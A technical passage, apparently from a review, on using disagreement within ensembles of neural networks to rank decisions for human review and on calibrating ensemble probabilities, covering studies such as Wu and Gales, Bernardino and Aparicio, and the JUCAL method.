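Black and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets, mostly concerning credit and medicine. They first compared single networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks were not unanimous on 4% to 10% of test cases in six of the data sets, and on 57% in German Credit, a small data set on loan risk. When the networks instead differed by one training example, the German Credit figure was 26%. Consistency depends on which part of the training procedure varies.

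No two selective ensembles of ten or more members gave conflicting answers on any test case. With ten members, they abstained on about 3% to 6% of cases in six data sets and on 29% in German Credit. With 20 members, the abstention rate fell to between 1% and 4% in the six data sets and to 16.5% in German Credit.

The test identifies the answer that the training procedure usually produces, but that answer can be wrong. On one data set, which concerned doses of the blood thinner warfarin, selective ensembles of 20 networks with different starting weights abstained on 3.1% of all cases and were right on 67.0%. They were wrong on 31% of the cases they answered, even though none of their answers conflicted.

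## Using disagreement to choose which decisions to check

When each decision has a confidence score, users can accept those with high scores, and the system can withhold the rest or send them to a person to check. Researchers call this selective prediction, and *probly* (2026), which describes software for comparing uncertainty methods, describes it as one of the most common tests of an uncertainty score.

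### Building a review queue

The procedure has four steps:

1. Combine the members' outputs and fix the ensemble's decision on every input.
2. Give each decision an uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the averaged prediction or the disagreement among members.
3. Sort the decisions from most to least uncertain.
4. Send decisions to reviewers from the top of the list until the budget runs out, and accept the rest.

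Holding the decisions constant makes the comparison of scores fair, because any difference in the number of errors caught then comes from how the scores rank those decisions.

Suppose a hospital's ensemble classifies 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, and the doctors have time to check 100. The table compares choosing scans at random with using a ranking that puts 60% of the errors among its first 100 scans.

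| | Random review | Ranked review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 100 checked scans | 5 | 30 |
| Errors among the 900 accepted scans | 45 | 20 |
| Error rate of accepted decisions | 5% | 2.2% |

Error capture is the share of all errors that reach the reviewers, here 60%. It depends on how many decisions the reviewers check, so a hospital should compare scores at the number of checks it can carry out. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes performance across every possible number of checks, including many that no hospital would choose.

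### When a check is worth its cost

If the hospital can choose how many scans to check, it has to weigh the cost of checks against the cost of errors. Suppose a check costs 2, an undetected error costs 40, and checks always catch errors. Accepting a decision that has probability p of being wrong costs 40p on average, so a check is worthwhile when

40p > 2, or p > 0.05

The doctors should therefore review every decision whose error probability exceeds 5%. In the example, 5% of decisions are wrong, so checking every scan and checking none both cost 2,000. Reviewing 100 scans at random also costs 2,000, with 200 for the checks and 1,800 for the 45 remaining errors. Ranked review costs only 1,000, with 200 for the checks and 800 for the 20 remaining errors, so all of the saving comes from the ranking.

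The 900 accepted scans have an average error rate of 2.2%, but the doctors may need to keep checking, because decisions on the next scans in the queue may still be wrong more than 5% of the time. The hospital can use past cases with known answers to count the errors in each successive part of the queue, and stop checking where fewer than 5% of decisions are wrong. Applying the rule to a single scan requires a calibrated probability of error, which disagreement is not, so a Jensen-Shannon disagreement of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of error.

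The same rule applies to refusing to answer, with the cost of leaving a case undecided replacing the cost of a check. If an undecided case costs 10 and an error costs 40, the system should refuse when the probability of error exceeds 10/40, or 25%.

Reviewers miss some errors. If a doctor corrects a wrong decision with probability d, a check saves 40pd on average and is worthwhile when p > 0.05/d. At d = 0.8, the threshold rises to 6.25%. The value of d can vary between scans. A doctor will do little better than the ensemble on an image too blurred for anyone to read. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the check saves 2, which only covers its cost. A clearer scan with p = 0.3 and d = 0.9 has a lower chance of error, but checking it saves 10.8.

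When some errors are more harmful than others, the queue should start with the decisions that have the highest expected harm, not the highest probability of error. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tests a related idea on photographs of diabetic eye disease. It splits the disagreement among 30 sampled versions of a network into a contribution from each disease grade, then ranks images by the contributions of the most serious grades. When the system accepted 80% of the images, the miss rate for serious cases was 30.2% with this ranking and 33.9% with a ranking by overall Jensen-Shannon disagreement. The advantage almost disappeared with Monte Carlo dropout, which samples versions of a network by switching off random units.

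### What disagreement could add to mean confidence

The entropy of the averaged prediction combines Jensen-Shannon disagreement with the members' own uncertainty, so ranking decisions by disagreement alone ignores that uncertainty. When there are only two possible answers, ranking by entropy or by mean confidence gives the same order, because both depend only on how close the averaged probability is to 0.5.

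Ranking scans by disagreement alone can leave many errors unchecked because it ignores the members' own uncertainty. It puts scans that every member scores at 0.5 at the end of the queue, alongside those that every member scores at 0.99. If the average scores are calibrated, half of the decisions at 0.5 are wrong, compared with 1% of those at 0.99.

Disagreement could still be useful alongside mean confidence. Two decisions with the same mean confidence might have different chances of being wrong, and the spread among ensemble members might show which is riskier. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) works out when this happens in a simple model.

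### The two-regime model

Their motivating case is a newsroom whose deepfake detectors flag more videos than its staff can check. In the model, each case has a true label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability. It also belongs to one of two regimes, ordinary or shifted, and nobody observes which. Member m outputs the logit

aₘ = yμ + u + εₘ

Here μ is the strength of the evidence for the right answer, and u is a random error that all members share, with variance s². The private error εₘ differs between members. Its variance is τ₀² in the ordinary regime and τ₁² ≥ τ₀² in the shifted one. Only the private errors make members disagree. Averaging over more members gradually removes these errors but does not reduce the shared one.

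The average logit varies around yμ with variance v = s² + τ²/M. Suppose the ensemble decides by the sign of the average logit, and let r be the distance of that average from zero. The decision is then wrong with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(2μr/v))

At the same r, a larger v means a higher chance of error, so a decision in the shifted regime is less reliable than one in the ordinary regime with the same average. A wide scatter of logits is evidence of the shifted regime, so disagreement can add information. If the private errors have the same variance in both regimes, scatter adds no information, and the entropy of the probability computed from the average logit gives the best possible ranking.

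Bernardino and Aparicio's main result limits how much knowing the regime can matter. The value of v differs between regimes by only (τ₁² − τ₀²)/M. They show that q rises with v at a rate of at most 0.23/v, and v is never smaller than s². So

q₁ − q₀ ≤ 0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M × s²)

The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The table applies the formulas to one of their settings (μ = 1, s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9) for a decision with r = 0.5.

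| Members | Error probability, ordinary regime | Error probability, shifted regime | Upper limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.8% | 22.1 points |
| 10 | 2.1% | 4.6% | 6.6 points |
| 50 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.3 points |

Meanwhile, scatter becomes a clearer sign of the regime as members are added. The KL divergence between the two regimes' scatter distributions grows in proportion to M − 1, from 5.8 nats with three members to 142 with 50. An engineer with 50 members could identify shifted cases almost perfectly, but would learn little from scatter about which decisions were wrong, because averaging has already removed most of the private error.

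The result assumes that shifted cases have larger private errors but no larger shared error. If s were instead 0.5 in the ordinary regime and 1 in the shifted one, then even with unlimited members, a decision with r = 0.5 would be wrong 1.8% of the time in the ordinary regime and 27% in the shifted one. Scatter would then be higher where errors are more common, and adding members would make it more useful. Many people who use disagreement as a warning have in mind something like this second case, where inputs are so unfamiliar that the members both scatter and err together. The model cannot show which version is closer to real ensembles.

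### Simulated review queues

Bernardino and Aparicio also simulated review queues in 40 settings, combining eight ensemble sizes from 3 to 50 with five ratios of τ₁ to τ₀ from 1 to 6. In each setting, they ran 200 repeats of 15 groups of 1,006 cases, with an average of 40% of cases shifted. The ensembles were wrong on 2.3% to 9.7% of cases.

These ensembles averaged probabilities, whereas the bound applies to ensembles that average logits. The two rules can give different decisions. For example, logits of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative average, but the corresponding probabilities average 0.64. The simulations are therefore separate evidence and do not directly test the bound.

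When 10% of decisions could be checked, ranking by Jensen-Shannon disagreement caught fewer errors than ranking by entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. For a hospital with 50 errors, that would mean catching 6 to 33 fewer. At the highest ratio, 6, where scatter is most informative about the regime, the shortfall grew from 13 points with three ensemble members to 57 points with 50.

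An approximation from the same paper helps explain the loss. When the members' logits differ only slightly,

Jensen-Shannon disagreement ≈ ½ × p̄(1 − p̄) × variance of the logits

If one decision has an average probability of 0.55 and a logit variance of 0.09, and another has an average of 0.95 and a variance of 0.81, their disagreement is about 0.011 and 0.019 respectively. Ranking by disagreement therefore puts the second decision ahead of the first in the queue, even though, if the averages are calibrated, the second would be wrong 5% of the time and the first 45% of the time.

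A logistic regression that used both entropy and scatter to predict errors gained little over entropy alone, and in two settings it was consistently worse. The researchers fitted it to about 15,000 simulated cases with known answers. Another score, which used the model's formulas to calculate each decision's error probability, gained at most 3.7 points. At a ratio of 6, its gain fell from 3.4 points with three members to 0.8 with 50. Those formulas are for averaged logits, so some other score might gain more than 3.7 points.

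The count of 40 out of 40 makes the result look broader than it is, because in eight of the settings the ratio is 1 and scatter carries no information about the regime. But disagreement also did worse at every other ratio, and in all 12 rows of a further check with four sets of parameters, by 12 to 66 points. The gap was smallest where the ensemble erred on 15% of cases. Checking 10% of cases could catch at most about two-thirds of those errors under any ranking, which leaves less room for scores to differ.

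Bernardino and Aparicio show that disagreement can be a much worse guide than entropy, and that measuring it more precisely does not necessarily help. They did not test any trained detector, so experiments with trained models are needed to find out how often this happens in practice.

### Trained models with the decisions held fixed

Several experiments have compared scores on the same decisions by the same trained ensemble. In the most thorough, a thyroid study, Sadib and colleagues chose Jensen-Shannon disagreement as their main score in advance because they wanted to know whether disagreement could identify images that a radiologist should see. In all five test sets, mean confidence ranked errors best and the variance of the members' probabilities came second, both ahead of Jensen-Shannon disagreement.

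The averaged prediction also did better in two other comparisons. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tested four fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) combined a random forest, boosted trees and a logistic regression to find faults in machines running at a speed not in the training data. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

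| Task | Mean confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid images | 0.031 | 0.045 (Jensen-Shannon), 0.036 (variance) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.028 | 0.034 (Jensen-Shannon) |
| Bearing faults | 0.405 | 0.445 (between decisions) |

On the bearing data, the entropy of the averaged prediction gave an area of 0.392, slightly better than mean confidence. The areas are large because the ensemble made many errors at the new speed.

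The CIFAR-100 results also show how the difference affects the share of errors a review queue would catch. The ensemble was right on 85.1% of images, and the paper reports its accuracy after removing the most uncertain 10%, 20% and 30%, which is enough to calculate that share.

| Share of images reviewed | Errors caught by mean confidence | Errors caught by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 34% |
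| 20% | 69% | 59% |
| 30% | 86% | 78% |

Disagreement did far better than random review, which would catch 10%, 20% and 30% of the errors, but at each budget it missed errors that ranking by mean confidence would have found. The gap is much smaller than in most of Bernardino and Aparicio's simulations. These figures come from a single run.

In the thyroid study, a single network's own confidence had an average area of 0.032, also better than the ensemble's Jensen-Shannon disagreement. This comparison is less exact because the single networks made slightly different decisions from the ensemble. Still, a hospital that trained five networks only to rank cases by their disagreement might have ranked them better using one network's confidence.

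The choice of score mattered less within the complete thyroid system. With thresholds set by the same procedure, the system sent 31% of images to a radiologist when it used Jensen-Shannon disagreement, 30% when it used variance and 32% when it used mean confidence. It suggested no biopsy for 0.39%, 0.22% and 0.14% of malignant images, respectively. The system's separate rule for middling average probabilities probably catches some of the cases that disagreement misses. Sadib and colleagues had no radiologist readings for the images sent to review, so they could not measure how many errors a doctor would have corrected.

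An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues considered only negative decisions in screening for diabetic eye disease, where an error means a missed case. Their ensemble had ten networks that differed in design, training images and other settings. Re-examining the most uncertain 5% of negative decisions reduced missed cases by 29.1% when they ranked decisions by average probability and by 26.1% when they ranked them by variance. Re-examining every case that either ranking selected found few additional errors, because the two rankings largely chose the same cases.

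Tan and colleagues explain the overlap with a model in which the members' probabilities for each image follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. They assume that the distribution's two parameters have the same sum, c, for every image. A distribution with mean m then has variance m(1 − m)/(1 + c), which depends only on the mean. With unlimited members, both scores would rank the negative decisions identically. Under their theory, the average is the more robust score when there are few members. But the assumption rules out two images with the same mean and different spreads, which is the only case in which spread could add information. The theory therefore explains why variance can be a poor substitute for the mean, but it can't be used to judge whether variance is useful alongside the mean.

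*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three ways of choosing which predictions to reject: by the uncertainty within ensemble members, by the uncertainty between them (their disagreement), or by the total. The total worked best on a data set of forest cover types. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* suggests a likely reason: errors on familiar inputs come both from ambiguous images and from gaps in what the models have learned, and disagreement is meant to capture only the gaps.

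*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) trains an additional network to predict which decisions are wrong. On a data set of car photographs, this network ranked decisions clearly better than a single model's confidence did, but no better than the averaged confidence of a five-network ensemble. This suggests that averaging already captures much of the available information about errors, although the experiment does not test disagreement as a separate input.

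The pattern has exceptions. At least one study of language models found that disagreement ranked errors better, and the order of the scores can also change on unfamiliar inputs.

### Results that leave the comparison open

Other studies show that disagreement is related to errors or difficult inputs but do not compare it with mean confidence. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that identify a bird's species in two stages. A detector first gives probabilities for 112 visible features, such as leg colour, and a simple classifier then uses these to choose among 200 species. With five detectors, the rank correlation between disagreement about the species and correctness ranged from −0.46 to −0.48, depending on the training method.

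The correlation of −0.46 between disagreement and correctness is fairly strong, and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82. Because correctness has only two values and the ensemble was right about 77% of the time, the correlation would be only about −0.72 even if disagreement ranked every error above every correct decision. But mean confidence might have done as well or better on the same birds.

The study also illustrates how disagreement can help a reviewer find which part of a decision to check. The system misidentified a photograph of a groove-billed ani as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. The detectors agreed that the plumage was black, but their probabilities for grey legs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Replacing these with their average removed a substantial part of the disagreement about the species. A reviewer who knew this could look at the legs first, but could not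 have learned where to look from a low mean confidence for the species.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, studied classifiers that separate real changes in the night sky from image artefacts. The spread of a deep ensemble's probabilities tended to be higher for faint signals (rank correlation of −0.290 between spread and signal strength) and for supernovae photographed long before or after their peak brightness (0.221). Both correlations are in the expected direction but weak. Across their methods, the link with signal strength came mainly from real events that the classifier identified correctly, and was much weaker among misclassified images. An uncertainty score can therefore follow a physical cause of difficulty without being good at finding errors.

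Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Deep Model Reference* that averaging lowers an ensemble's confidence on some correct decisions, making them harder to distinguish from errors. This seems to be an argument against using mean confidence. They proposed letting one network make the decision and scoring it by the average probability that all the networks give to that network's answer. They tested both methods with three networks on a set of everyday photographs, setting each method's threshold to accept 95% of its correct decisions. The ensemble also accepted 51% of its errors, while the new method accepted 33%.

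However, the two methods make different decisions. Suppose three networks give a healthy patient's scan disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.47, so the ensemble correctly answers "no disease", with a low confidence of 0.53. If the first network makes the decision, the answer is wrongly "disease", with a score of 0.47. The decision is worse, but the measured ranking improves because the low score now belongs to an error instead of a correct decision.

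In the photograph test, the ensemble was 84.4% accurate and the single network 80.8%. For every 10,000 photographs, the ensemble would accept about 790 errors and send 1,190 cases to review, while the single network would accept about 630 errors and send 1,700 to review. These figures don't show which is better, because the ensemble would also accept fewer errors if reviewers checked another 510 of its decisions. Zheng and colleagues have shown that averaging can reduce confidence in correct answers, but they haven't shown that another score would rank the ensemble's own decisions better.

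### Choosing a score

Mean confidence or the entropy of the averaged prediction is a better default than disagreement for finding ordinary errors. Disagreement is worth adding to the ranking only if, on labelled cases, it increases the share of errors caught within the number of cases reviewers will be able to check. That test needs many errors, because with only 50 errors and a capture rate of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Comparing both scores on the same errors reduces the noise, but a gain as small as Bernardino and Aparicio's 3.7 points would still be hard to detect.

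Combining mean confidence with disagreement is most promising when there is a group of inputs on which ensemble members both disagree more and share more errors. To check for this, an engineer can sort labelled cases into bands of similar mean confidence and see whether the decisions with more disagreement in each band are wrong more often. If they are not, giving disagreement extra weight will only move correct decisions up the queue.

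Disagreement alone is better suited to purposes other than finding errors. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) distinguishes a system that should refuse whenever it is likely to be wrong from one that should refuse only when it lacks knowledge. The first should use total uncertainty, and the second should use epistemic uncertainty alone. The second can accept a decision about a very random outcome if even the best possible predictor would do no better. Disagreement is a reasonable score for the second system to the extent that it measures missing knowledge, which depends on how the engineer built the ensemble. It may also suit a hospital whose specialists can settle cases that divide the networks but cannot read blurred scans any better than the networks can. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) finds that Jensen-Shannon disagreement works best for detecting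 unfamiliar inputs. Selective ensembles refuse to answer when the vote is close, to avoid decisions that a new training run might reverse.

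## Turning disagreement into calibrated probabilities

A hospital that checks every decision with more than a 5% chance of error needs a calibrated probability, and neither a vote share nor a variance is one. In the earlier five-member example, unanimous decisions, which have a vote share of 1, were wrong 1.1% of the time in one version and 11.5% in another. The variance of the members' probabilities never exceeds 0.25, so it can't be a probability of error either.

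### Fitting a score to held-out cases

To convert a score into a probability, an engineer needs labelled cases that no member saw in training. With votes, counting is enough. If 40 held-out scans had a 3–2 vote and the ensemble was wrong on 18 of them, the estimated chance of error after a 3–2 vote is 45%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. For a continuous score s, such as the variance, the engineer can fit a curve:

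probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

The constants a and b are the values that give the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. If b is close to zero, the score carries little information about errors. The engineer can also add mean confidence to the formula, so that two scans with the same variance but different means get different probabilities.

Training examples can't replace held-out cases. A large network can fit its training examples perfectly, so the members would agree on all of them and make no errors, and a curve fitted to those results would give near-certain probabilities for new scans. The held-out cases also have to resemble future ones, because the curve can become inaccurate when the inputs change.

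Most research on calibrating ensembles starts from the averaged prediction, which is already a probability, and corrects it. The correction needed depends on whether the average is overconfident or underconfident.

### Why averaging calibrated members gives underconfidence

Suppose that half of all scans show a disease, and that two members each give it a probability of 0.8 on the same scan. Suppose also that their evidence is independent, meaning that among patients with the disease, and among patients without it, one member's output doesn't help to predict the other's. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, the two pieces of evidence multiply:

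1 × 4 × 4 = 16, and 16/17 = 0.94

The average is still 0.8, which is underconfident because the members relied on different evidence. If they had relied on the same evidence, 0.8 would have been correct. Their outputs are the same in both situations, so only labelled cases can show how much to raise the average.

The table extends the example to all scans. Each member is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The last column applies to overconfident members, which come up below.

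| | Share of scans | Decisions that are right | Mean confidence if members say 0.8 | Mean confidence if members say 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree | 68% | 94% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Members disagree | 32% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All scans | 100% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Members that say 0.8 are perfectly calibrated, but their average has a mean confidence of 0.70 and is right 80% of the time.

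Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give a general argument that doesn't require independence:

1. On any input, a member gives its own favourite answer at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's answer.
2. The ensemble's mean confidence is therefore never higher than the average of its members' confidences.
3. If each member's average confidence over the test set equals its accuracy, the ensemble's average confidence is at most the average member's accuracy.
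4. If the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, its accuracy must exceed its confidence.

An ensemble that is more accurate than its calibrated members needs further adjustment to be calibrated itself. For example, if calibrated members are 80% accurate on average and the ensemble is 84% accurate, the ensemble is underconfident by at least 4 percentage points. This argument concerns averages over a whole test set, and Wu and Gales note that it doesn't show what happens at each level of confidence.

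The ambiguity identity shows how large the effect is when the measure is squared error. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Averaging this over the members gives p̄(1 − p̄) minus the ambiguity, and by the identity the ensemble's error is lower than the members' average error by the ambiguity again. So, averaged over all inputs,

squared error of the ensemble = p̄(1 − p̄) − 2 × ambiguity

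If the average were calibrated, its error would be p̄(1 − p̄). The ensemble's actual error is lower than its own probabilities imply, by twice the ambiguity. In the two-member example, p̄(1 − p̄) averages 0.189 and the ambiguity averages 0.029, so the actual error is 0.189 − 2 × 0.029 = 0.131. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves this relation for a family of scores. "Linear pool" is the forecasting term for a weighted average of probabilities.

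Disagreement among calibrated members therefore measures how underconfident their average prediction is. This is nearly the opposite of the usual reading, in which disagreement is a reason to trust the ensemble less. Both readings can hold because the extra confidence is justified over the whole set of inputs, not on the particular scans where members disagree. In the table, it is justified only on the scans where they agree.

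Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. They correct the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two constants they fit to data. The average is unchanged when both constants are 1. When both are 3, an average of p̄ becomes 10p̄³ − 15p̄⁴ + 6p̄⁵, which raises 0.8 to 0.942 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This is almost exactly the correction that the two-member example needs. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method to forecasts of numerical outcomes.

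### Why averaging can help overconfident members

Modern neural networks are often overconfident, and averaging then moves their confidence in the right direction by lowering it. In the last column of the table, the ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated, even though each of its two members always assigns its answer a probability of 0.95 and is right only 80% of the time. Where the members agree, their average of 0.95 is close to the true 94%. Where they disagree, the average falls to 0.5, which matches the true rate exactly.

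The members' overconfidence and the underconfidence from averaging happened to cancel in this example. If the members had claimed 0.99, their average would have been too high wherever they agreed. If they had always made the same errors, averaging would have left their confidence at 0.95 and their accuracy at 80%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that Hora found in 2004 that averaging could worsen calibration when the forecasts were already calibrated and improve it when they were overconfident.

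### Calibrating before or after averaging

An engineer can apply temperature scaling to each member and then average, or average first and scale the result. With two possible answers, dividing the logit by a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. Scaling the average therefore turns 0.8 into 0.94, which completely corrects the two-member example. Calibrating the members would change nothing in that example because they are already calibrated.

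Wu and Gales tested both orders on CIFAR-100, using 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for fitting the temperatures and 10,000 for testing. When they chose the temperature that best calibrated the individual members, the averaged predictions were underconfident. The best temperature for the ensemble was consistently lower than the best one for its members, as the theory predicts. They also compared the two orders with temperatures fitted to minimise expected calibration error (ECE). The table gives the ECE on the test images.

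| Network design | Ensemble accuracy | No scaling | Scaling before averaging | Scaling after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.3% | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet | 83.5% | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Scaling after averaging was at least as good for every design, but clearly better only for LeNet, which is old and much less accurate. For the other three, the differences were within the reported variation. Scaling the average to minimise ECE also worsened the log loss for DenseNet-100, from 0.670 to 0.685.

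Rahaman and Thiery, who tested ensembles trained on few examples, also recommend scaling the average. In text-classification experiments by Heiss and colleagues, however, scaling each member first generally did better on log loss and ranking than scaling the average, but it was among the worst methods on ECE.

The two orders affect ranking differently. When there are two possible answers, scaling the average can't change the ranking of decisions at all. The scaled probability is

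p̄ᵀ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

and p̄ᵀ is just a label for the result. For any positive T, it rises whenever p̄ rises, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. Every decision therefore stays the same, and the decision with the highest confidence before scaling still has the highest confidence afterwards. Tuesday's scan, with outputs from 0.12 to 0.98, has the same average as a scan on which all five members say 0.6, so the two will receive the same probability at every temperature. If labelled cases showed that decisions like Tuesday's were wrong more often, no temperature could express it.

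With three or more possible answers, scaling the average can change the order of decisions by top probability. Averages of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have a slightly higher top probability than averages of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At T = 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second decision ranks higher. The effect is tiny in practice, and in the tests by Heiss and colleagues, scaling the average left measures of ranking almost unchanged.

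Scaling members before averaging can change the ranking of cases by confidence even when there are only two possible answers, because it affects confident and unconfident members differently. Suppose two members give 0.99 and 0.30 on one scan, and both give 0.65 on another. The averages are 0.645 and 0.65. If each member is first scaled at T = 2, the averages become 0.65 and 0.58, and the first scan now has the higher confidence.

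### Comparing methods fairly

Temperature affects log loss so much that comparing two unscaled ensembles may show only which one happened to start closer to its best temperature. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) warn researchers to compare log loss only after giving each method its best temperature (*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*).

One of their experiments compared two deep ensembles on ImageNet. Members of the first all saw the centre of each photograph, while members of the second each saw a different random crop, sometimes flipped. The random crops improved accuracy but gave a worse log loss before temperature scaling. After scaling, they gave the better log loss, so a researcher who compared only the unscaled log losses would have rejected the better method.

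Fitting the temperature to the same images used for the final measurement would make the log loss look better than it should. Ashukha and colleagues therefore split the test set at random into two halves, fitted the temperature on each half and measured log loss on the other. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. Log loss was more strongly correlated with accuracy after scaling (above 0.95) than before (above 0.86), so much of the remaining difference between methods was due to accuracy.

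### JUCAL's two constants

A single temperature makes every prediction more confident or every prediction less confident. An ensemble may need both changes at once, for instance if it is underconfident where its members agree and overconfident where they differ. JUCAL, which Heiss and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a second constant to adjust the disagreement separately. It works on any trained ensemble whose members output probabilities:

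1. Divide every member's logits by a constant c₁. Values below 1 make each member more confident, and values above 1 make it less confident.
2. Calculate the mean of the members' scaled logits for each answer.
3. Multiply each member's distance from that mean by a second constant, c₂. Values above 1 spread the members further apart, and values below 1 bring them closer together.
4. Convert each member's new logits into probabilities and average them.

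If f is a member's original logit and f̄ is the mean over the members, the new logit is

f̄/c₁ + (c₂/c₁) × (f − f̄)

JUCAL chooses the constants by trying a coarse grid of pairs on labelled calibration cases, keeping the pair with the lowest log loss, and then searching a finer grid around it. Two familiar methods are special cases. JUCAL scales each member before averaging when c₂ = 1, and averages the members' logits when c₂ = 0.

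As an illustration, the table applies c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 2 to two scans that both start with an average of 0.6. The logits are for disease, with the logit for no disease set to zero.

| | Five members at 0.6 | Tuesday's scan |
|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.41 each | 3.89, 2.20, 0.62, −0.62, −1.99 |
| After dividing by c₁ | 0.81 each | 7.78, 4.39, 1.24, −1.24, −3.98 |
| After stretching by c₂ | 0.81 each | 13.93, 7.15, 0.84, −4.11, −9.61 |
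| New probabilities | 0.69 each | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70, 0.02, 0.00 |
| New average | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The ensemble is now more confident on the scan where its members agree and less confident on the scan where they don't. c₂ multiplies each member's distance from the mean, so it has no effect where all members give the same logits. JUCAL therefore can't single out an error that every member makes in the same way.

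Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL mainly on six text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The candidate members were fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. Each ensemble was built greedily, by adding whichever model most reduced log loss on the calibration set at each of 5 or 50 steps. Each task had a full version and one in which the models trained on 10% of the data.

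JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20% compared with the best existing calibration methods. A prediction set contains every answer that the system can't rule out, so a smaller set leaves less for a person to resolve. In most of these tests, the set had to include the true answer 99% of the time. For ensembles of 50 on the full data sets, log loss was between 2% and 13% lower than with temperature scaling of the average.

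The table compares the log loss of an ensemble of 5 using JUCAL with that of an ensemble of 50 using ordinary temperature scaling, which needs about ten times as much computation for each prediction.

| Task | Full data: 5 with JUCAL | Full data: 50 with scaling | 10% of data: 5 with JUCAL | 10% of data: 50 with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| News | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.197 | 0.196 |
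| SST-2 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.140 | 0.132 |
| SetFit | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.368 | 0.359 |
| Tweet | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| IMDB | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.130 | 0.126 |

The smaller ensemble had the lower log loss on four of the six full data sets, but on only one of the six reduced ones. Better calibration can sometimes replace extra members, but apparently less often when the members have had less training data.

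JUCAL also improved ranking, but scaling the average did not. On SetFit with 50 members, the error rate averaged over every possible share of rejected cases fell from 9.8% to 7.6%. Some of that gain may come from better decisions, because JUCAL can change which answer has the highest average.

The calibration sets contained between 5,000 and 112,000 labelled texts, and Heiss and colleagues list this large size as a limitation. It matters most for the six reduced data sets, where the calibration set was always larger than the training set. For the smaller version of Tweet, for example, the models trained on 2,748 examples and the calibration set had 5,497. An engineer with so few labels would normally use most of them for training, so these tests don't show how well JUCAL works when labels are scarce.

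### Uncertainty about a mean and about a new outcome

When an ensemble predicts a number, calibration means that, for example, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. That value can be an average or a single outcome. Suppose an ensemble predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital after an operation. A confidence interval is a range for the average stay of all patients with the same recorded details. A prediction interval is a range for this patient's stay, and it has to be wider because similar patients recover at different speeds.

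Heskes (1996), in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, splits the error accordingly:

outcome − prediction = (true average − prediction) + (outcome − true average)

The confidence interval accounts for only the first bracket, the error in the estimated average. The prediction interval also accounts for the second bracket, the variation of individual outcomes around the true average.

If the two parts are independent, their variances add. Suppose the uncertainty about the average has a variance of 1 and the variation between patients has a variance of 9. With normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval is the prediction plus or minus 2.0 days, and the 95% prediction interval is the prediction plus or minus 6.2 days. Unlimited training data would shrink the confidence interval to zero width but would only narrow the prediction interval to plus or minus 5.9 days.

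Heskes estimated the uncertainty about the average from the spread of networks trained on bootstrap samples. To estimate the noise, he compared each example's outcome with the average prediction of the networks that had not trained on it, then subtracted the part due to spread. In a test with 50 data points and 25 networks, intervals meant to contain 68% of new outcomes contained 65%. Intervals from a simpler method, which ignored the spread and measured noise on the training examples, contained 58%. Heskes attributed most of the improvement to using held-out errors. The spread mattered mainly where training data were sparse, because it widened the intervals there. Heskes assumed that the networks have no shared bias, and acknowledged that this assumption generally makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

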